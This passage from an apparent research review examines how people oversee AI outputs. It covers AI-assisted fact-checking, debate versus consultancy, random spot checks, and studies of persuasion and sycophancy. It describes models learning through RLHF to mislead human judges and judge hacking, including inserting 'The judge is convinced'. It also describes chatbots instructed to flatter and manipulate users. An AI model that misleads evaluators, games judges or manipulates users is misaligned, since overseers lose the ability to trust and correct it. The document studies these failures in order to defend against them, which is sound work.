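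The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for a typical online participant and 80.6% for a majority vote of several participants. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, versus 71.3% for the majority vote. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

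The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people judge the low-confidence sentences. They compared nine ways of showing its work, each with a separate group of about 70 people. Three of the ten groups show the main pattern:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 61% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79% | 64% |
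| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is a rough figure calculated from that group's overall accuracy. The full display helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so its overall effect was small. Showing only search results and quotes helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. This was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67% to 73%.

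Leaving out the verdict resembles cognitive forcing, because people can't accept a conclusion they never see. Jain and colleagues also make this connection. Unlike a delayed reveal, this display never shows the verdict, but it gives people the material they need to reach one. Showing search results without the selected quotes made no difference, so much of the benefit probably came from the AI finding the relevant passage.

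With more raters per sentence, the majority vote of people who saw the quotes was correct on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Combining their votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This is one of the few demonstrations that people can improve on an AI that outperforms them.

This result has several limitations. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. The result also relies on several people voting on each sentence, which isn't possible for an overseer working alone. Some of the extra raters had already practiced in the earlier experiments. When practiced raters later worked without AI assistance, their combined accuracy was 90.3%, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

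People also did not check most of the AI's confident verdicts. Based on the published figures, the AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people reviewed, so even perfect reviewers could not have raised overall accuracy above about 93.5%. But reviewing every sentence would not have helped. On the low-confidence sentences, people who saw the quotes were about three times as likely to depart from the AI's verdict when it was wrong as when it was right. To improve accuracy, they needed a ratio of only 1.5 on those sentences, but would have needed about 7 across all the sentences.

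### Practice and assistance

In a third round with the same pool of raters, unassisted people judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Some of this gain may have occurred because people who found the task difficult stopped taking part. On the low-confidence sentences, the quotes no longer improved accuracy. The full display with verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate than they were without assistance.

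This makes sense if practiced raters have more right answers to lose. Following a verdict that is right 60% of the time does little harm to a rater who is nearly guessing, but it lowers the accuracy of one who would otherwise be right 75% of the time. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers will have to keep adapting the assistance as people's skills change. A company that tested an interface on new employees could find a year later that it was making their judgments less accurate.

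The improvement in unassisted accuracy is encouraging because it suggests that people can become better at recognizing errors, not just more willing to look for them. But the raters were checking single sentences that a web search could often settle. They also had far more errors to practice on than an overseer of a very strong model would, because the AI's low-confidence answers were wrong about 40% of the time. In a separate experiment, paying people a bonus for getting at least 80% right did not stop them from following the AI's wrong verdicts.

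### What debate adds

Unlike a forcing step, debate can give judges facts and objections they would not have thought of, so it is mainly meant to raise *k*, the chance of recognizing an error on inspection.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of AI oversight in 2018. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judges couldn't read, and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and were less accurate as a result.

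Consultancy was a weak baseline in many of these comparisons because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A chatbot in ordinary use argues for the answer it chooses, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than with a modern frontier model that chose its own answer.

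Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair was about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then concluded that they weren't viable.

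Each participant chose a statement and rated their confidence before the debate began, so this was also a commitment-first protocol. They then read three rounds of argument between two copies of the model, one defending each statement, and chose again. Another group instead questioned a single copy, which the researchers had assigned to defend either the true or the false statement. The whole project included 507 people, but these two groups were much smaller:

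| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 41% | 51% |
| Right at the end | 58% | 49% |
| Gave up a right answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but consultancy did not. People with a wrong first answer corrected it about equally often in both groups, but people with a right first answer abandoned it 44% of the time after talking to a consultant, compared with 11% after a debate (last two rows). Recording a judgment first did not stop many people in the consultancy group from abandoning right answers, while the debate seems to have given people a reason to keep them.

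In one debate about supersonic flight, for instance, the model's argument for the true statement included the fact that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A judge who had heard of Concorde could then see that the other side's account was inconsistent with this fact. Asking that judge to think again might eventually have helped them remember Concorde, but the debate supplied the example immediately and showed why it was relevant.

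The gain is less certain than it looks because the debate group happened to start below chance, so people who switched answers at random would have improved somewhat. If the 23 people who changed their answers had been a random selection, about 13 or 14 of them would have moved to the true statement, whereas 19 did. The difference between the two groups' final scores, 58% and 49%, is also small for groups of this size. Accuracy on a related topic, tested after the debate, was also 58%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

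A score of 58% is also far too low for overseeing a model that is usually right. The five commercial AI models used as judges answered between 85% and 93% of the same kind of questions correctly before seeing any debate. A participant who accepted any of those models' answers would probably have done much better than one who judged a debate. Majority votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and having judges discuss the debate brought no further gain.

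Carro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. No subject experts checked the statements, which were short factual claims that didn't require long chains of reasoning. Participants could not look anything up, so they had to judge from plausibility whether a debater had invented a fact. The researchers also didn't train the models to win debates, and a model trained in ways that mislead judges could be harder to resist.

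Showing people both sides can also have little effect on their accuracy. One of the displays Jain and colleagues tested was a simple debate, with one fact-check supporting a sentence's accuracy and another disputing it. The debate did not make people follow the AI's errors, but it didn't help them when the AI was right either, and their accuracy was about the same as with no assistance. The display had twice as much text as any other, and people may have ignored it.

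Experiments with weak AI judges give a clearer idea of when a second opinion helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second copy criticize or endorse the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, the judge did better with debate than with input only from the model that wrote the solution. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage over the judge, and the judge checked much less after receiving the critic's response.

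A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The results of Carro and colleagues show that AI judges may not behave like people. But if people also tend to summarize an objection instead of checking it, a forcing step could be useful inside a debate. For example, the judge might have to run the input that the critic says will break the program before deciding. This would ensure that someone checks the specific problem the critic raises. None of these experiments combined debate with a forcing step.

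### Checks that don't require understanding the whole answer

A person can run an input that should break a program without understanding the program. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when people can rely on such checks to accept or reject a claim they could never have worked out themselves. They draw on interactive proofs from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a far more powerful prover that may be lying.

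In one example, an organizer reviews an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Without knowing how the AI made the schedule, the organizer can pick one of its requirements at random, such as a speaker's availability at a certain time, and check it against fixed records. If the schedule has J requirements and breaks at least one, this check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing a conflict. The AI can't lower that chance with a persuasive explanation, because the organizer's decision depends only on the records.

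Checking requirements at random saves less work when errors are rarer. If a schedule breaks 10 of its 100 requirements, checking 25 at random will expose a conflict about 95% of the time. If it breaks only one, the organizer must check 95 to have the same chance. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find the isolated mistake that a very capable model might make.

Some mathematical tests solve this by making one mistake affect many possible checks. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers (matrix multiplication). In a test devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds, the verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies both the original tables and the claimed answer by it, and compares the results. If the answer is wrong anywhere, the results will differ at least half the time. Five tests will miss a wrong answer at most once in 32 attempts. For tables with 100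 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a million multiplications, while each test takes about 10,000 multiplications and some additions.

Zhang and colleagues drop classical theory's assumption that the verifier never makes mistakes and include the chance that a person carries out a check wrongly. Each additional check makes it less likely that a false claim gets through, but also adds a chance that a true claim is wrongly rejected. If someone performs each check correctly 98% of the time, a review of five checks will accept a true claim at least 90% of the time, assuming the AI answers every question adequately. With 20 checks, that guarantee falls to 67%. The researchers show that several small checks can still be more reliable than one large one if splitting up the work makes each part sufficiently easier.

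This suggests a better kind of forcing step than asking overseers to write down their reasons. A system could require the overseer to compare three randomly chosen items with the original records and enter what the records show. Overseers could not complete this step by repeating the model's argument, and software could often check their entries. The step would still require attention, but its chance of exposing an error would depend much less on the overseer's expertise.

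So far, the case for it is theoretical. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without human participants. Answers that did not change under questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2020 in which people each judged a single step of an argument. Those judgments varied widely, and combining them did not give a reliable verdict.

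The method also works only for claims that someone can break into checks with a known chance of failing. A schedule or a calculation allows this, but a business strategy or a medical recommendation usually doesn't. For research-level mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so the overseer doesn't have to follow the proof. But they still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original claim, and for a specialized result that takes someone who understands both.

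## Experiments with persuasive and sycophantic models

Unlike a program that checks proofs, a human overseer can be persuaded by a fluent explanation. A model may argue well for a wrong answer, which makes the error harder to recognize. It may agree with what the overseer already thinks, which removes a reason to look for errors. And if its developer trained it on people's approval, it may have learned to produce work that looks right whether or not it is. One model can do all three, and a measure that helps against one may not help against the others.

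### What makes AI persuasive

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and earned bonuses based on how they did relative to the AI.

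The debaters moved people's opinions about 8 points toward the proposal and the AI moved them about 13 points, compared with a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. This limit also cut the fact-checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.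 People seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a similar pattern across 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Larger models tended to be more persuasive. Further training and prompting also increased persuasion when they made a model's replies denser with information. But the most persuasive models and prompts tended to produce the least accurate information.

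An agent's report on a long task can easily contain dozens of checkable claims. If people respond to the number of claims, a detailed report will seem more convincing to an overseer even when the extra details have nothing to do with the step that failed.

### Whether deliberation protects people

A forcing step makes people spend more time on an output, which also increases their exposure to any argument it contains for a wrong answer.

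Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people a debate about a short detective story they had not read. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of them the real culprit. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had one side's arguments rewritten to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for example by making them longer, adding jargon or including logical fallacies. The rewriting shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The rewritten side was wrong as often as it was right, so the shift came from the style of its arguments rather than from its being right.

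Participants could not skim the debates, because each speech stayed on the screen for a minimum time and they had to mark it as read before going on. The researchers also excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. The enforced pauses didn't make people immune to persuasion. They may have helped somewhat, but no group read without them, so the experiment can't show whether they did. Ordinary persuasive writing may have a smaller effect than the experiment found, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

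What people paid attention to may matter more than how long they spent. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better reasoners may simply be more likely to look for physical evidence, but the result fits the pattern in the experiments on AI plans, where the more useful question directed people to something they could check. Noticing the manipulation may also help. Only about 30% of people correctly identified the rewritten side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

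Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. They limited the length and speed of the AI's messages together, so the experiment can't show whether a delay alone would have worked. But persuasion closely followed the number of claims, so a designer might protect overseers better by shortening what they read than by giving them more time to read it.

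Recording an answer first doesn't reliably prevent persuasion either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI framed its arguments around the person's circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. People who received tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's correctness and trustworthiness were not detectably higher. An employer that surveyed its overseers' trust in a model could therefore miss a large change in how often they deferred to it. The researchers had chosen stocks that were about equally good, so reconsidering was not a mistake, and the experiment shows only that a recorded judgment can be easy to change.

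### Agreement that makes people more confident

A sycophantic model makes overseers more confident in the opinion they already hold. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule behind sequences of numbers while an AI supplied examples. When the AI chose examples that fit the person's own guess, people were less likely to discover the rule and became more confident. A GPT model with its default behavior had much the same effect, and its users' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. Random examples of the true rule worked better because some of them contradicted people's guesses. An AI can therefore mislead people using only true examples, by choosing which ones to show.

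Sycophantic models have a similar effect in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic responses were more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those who received other responses.

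Yet sycophancy doesn't always change what people conclude. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that had different instructions. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, though this result was less certain after correcting for the number of tests. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

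People liked the accuracy-first version least. They rated its respectfulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The researchers had told it to remain respectful, and they could not determine whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it. In the meal experiment, too, people performed best with the designs they liked least. Overseers allowed to choose their own assistant might pick the one least likely to correct them.

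The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. It agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral model would agree about half the time. When a simulated user kept defending a wrong answer to a factual question, the ordinary version ended up right 59.6% of the time and the accuracy-first version 81.9%. The two were about equally accurate on general-knowledge questions without such pressure, so the ordinary version evidently gave up many answers it could get right.

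Naveed and Fain also cite an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues that is closer to an overseer's work. In it, sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions while they solved a technical problem.

### Hiding the overseer's answer

A commitment-first protocol gives less protection if a sycophantic model sees the overseer's recorded answer and repeats it. The following calculation illustrates how much this could matter, but it is not an experimental result.

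Suppose an overseer gets 70% of two-answer questions right, the model gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the overseer's answer is hidden from the model, the two agree on 66% of the questions and are right on 95% of those. Now suppose the model sees the overseer's answer and repeats it in half of the cases where it would have disagreed. The two now agree on 83% of the questions but are right on only 80% of those. The table also shows this calculation for a model that is 99% accurate.

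| | 90% accurate model | 99% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden: share of agreements that are right | 95% | 99.6% |
| Answer visible: share of agreements that are right | 80% | 82% |
| Answer hidden: share of questions with a disagreement | 34% | 30% |
| Answer visible: share of questions with a disagreement | 17% | 15% |

When the model echoes the overseer this often, an answer they agree on is less likely to be right than the model's own answer would have been. The loss is larger with the stronger model, because nearly every answer it drops to agree with the overseer was right. Each remaining disagreement is as informative as before, but there are half as many, and many of the missing ones would have corrected the overseer.

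Half is an arbitrary rate, and the real rate probably depends on the question. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question in one of Naveed and Fain's tests, the four versions changed an otherwise correct answer only 3.0% to 9.7% of the time. Assessments of quality were much easier to sway. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, the ordinary version gave more positive feedback in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties. An overseer who tells a model "I think this plan is sound" and asks for its opinion may therefore learn very little from the answer.

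Models also use what they know about a judge to choose what to argue. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described a judge to four models and let them choose which side of a moral or otherwise subjective question to defend. They designed each judge's personality to conflict with the model's usual answer, but the models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. The judge was another AI, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a human overseer, but it suggests that a model could use a recorded judgment in this way.

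Hiding people's first answers from the AI would not stop it from persuading them, though. Carro and colleagues hid these answers in the later experiment, which compared debate with consultancy, but people who questioned a single consultant still often abandoned correct answers. Consultancy also made people more confident.

An overseer can also give their answer away through the questions they ask. One way around this is for both the overseer and the model to record their answers before the conversation starts, without the model seeing the overseer's. They can then discuss any difference, and the overseer can see whether the model changes its answer because of new evidence or just because someone objected. None of these experiments compared human overseers whose answers were hidden from the model with those whose answers it could see.

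### Training that rewards approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's ratings of outputs, build a scorer that predicts those ratings, and adjust the model to score higher. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the model can improve its score by producing more wrong answers that people approve.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two small models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers paid them more for correct judgments.

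After the training, people approved more of the outputs, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. On the reading questions, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. With a different scorer, that share rose from 47% to 70%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The programming students usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers built a scorer that rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. The programming model learned to write programs that passed the students' tests but were partly wrong. Its code also became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people commonly check for. The model that answered reading questions learned to select or invent evidence for its wrong answers.

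In the earlier formula, training of this kind lowers *k*, the chance that someone who inspects an error recognizes it. With the first scorer, the catch rate on the reading questions fell from 59% to 35%, even though judging the answers was participants' only task. If the same drop happened to an overseer who inspects 30% of wrong outputs, a forcing step would have to raise that share to about 50% to restore the original catch rate. Participants had three minutes, which is not enough to read a passage of several thousand words, so they might have caught more errors with more time.

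Researchers now use the term "judge hacking" for when a model exploits weaknesses in whoever evaluates it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured it during training, with AI judges instead of people. Two small models practiced school mathematics problems, and a judge that could not see the correct answers scored their solutions. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of them, but the judges accepted more solutions in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance. In one, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

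One of the accepted solutions correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. Anyone who redid the sum would catch the error, so a forcing step that required overseers to redo it would work well here. A similar step would not catch a fabricated quotation unless the overseer had the source.

The quality of the judge made a large difference. The best judge went from accepting about a fifth of wrong solutions before training to about half late in training, while the others ended up accepting 76% to 99%. This suggests that improving overseers' ability to recognize errors would limit how many wrong solutions they accept. However, all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, which is the reverse of a person overseeing a far stronger model.

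Some tricks that work on AI judges probably wouldn't work on people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a model that learned to include statements such as "The judge is convinced" in its answers. But a model trained on people's decisions would learn what works on people. If a developer trained a model on the decisions of overseers who always answered the same forcing questions, the model could learn to produce outputs that satisfy those questions, much as the programs learned to pass simple tests. Changing the questions might help prevent this as well as habituation.

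### A test of defenses during a conversation

Most research on cognitive forcing involves a single suggestion, but a chatbot can manipulate someone over many turns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in this kind of conversation using AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog beside the chat window that barks and shows a message when a separate AI detects manipulation.

Their 150 participants, in five groups of 30, planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies, for example by flattering them, favoring a brand or claiming to have human memories. The researchers recorded whether people followed the advice that came with the manipulation.

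| Group | Manipulative advice followed |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference, although the researchers had predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best. The two warnings did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that forcing made things worse, but it also gives no sign that forcing helped.

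The reply requirement may have been too easy to satisfy, since people could type anything. The detector also raised about four false alarms per person, and people may stop taking the questions seriously after answering several pointless ones. The warning, by contrast, told people what kind of manipulation to look for, much as the safety net in German breast screening showed radiologists where to look.

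People rarely noticed the manipulation. They could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. They flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed the advice in 77%. The dismissable warning changed what people did without making them flag more messages, so a company that counted only flags would have missed the warning's effect.

Following manipulative advice was not always a mistake, however, because a suggestion that comes with a compliment can still be good. The hotel choice was more clearly a mistake, since the chatbot recommended a hotel with a higher price and lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable warning. The compliance figures cover only manipulative advice, so they don't measure whether the warnings also discouraged people from following good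 suggestions.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues knew of no earlier test of cognitive forcing against this kind of multi-turn manipulation, and no later one seems to have appeared. The closest study is *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), which compares six ways of adding friction to a chatbot during a writing task. It examines how involved people are and how they adapt their work, but not whether they resist manipulation.

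### From political opinions to checking work

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of the participants who opposed a proposal still did not support it after talking to the AI. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an overseer approves a command within minutes, before the effect has had time to fade.

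Overseers may be harder to persuade than people discussing politics because they can check what they are told. A programmer can run the code and an accountant can compare a figure with the records, while a policy opinion has no right answer to look up. The persuaders in most of these experiments were also told to persuade, unlike a coding agent that is only reporting its work.

On the other hand, most people already have some view on a question like a four-day workweek, but may have none on whether a step in an unfamiliar proof is valid. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people can mistake polished style for reliability, which is easier to do when they can't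 judge the content. Overseers may also spend many hours a week with the same model, far longer than anyone spent in these experiments.

The detective debates and the study of feedback training are the closest to an overseer's job, because their questions had right answers and people earned more for finding them. In both, people accepted claims more often after changes that did not make the claims more likely to be true. Neither used professionals reviewing their own organization's work, who could take longer, ask a colleague or test the result. Those options would help most with errors that someone can check outside the conversation. When an overseer can assess a claim only by reading the model's explanation, the political experiments may still be a fair guide.
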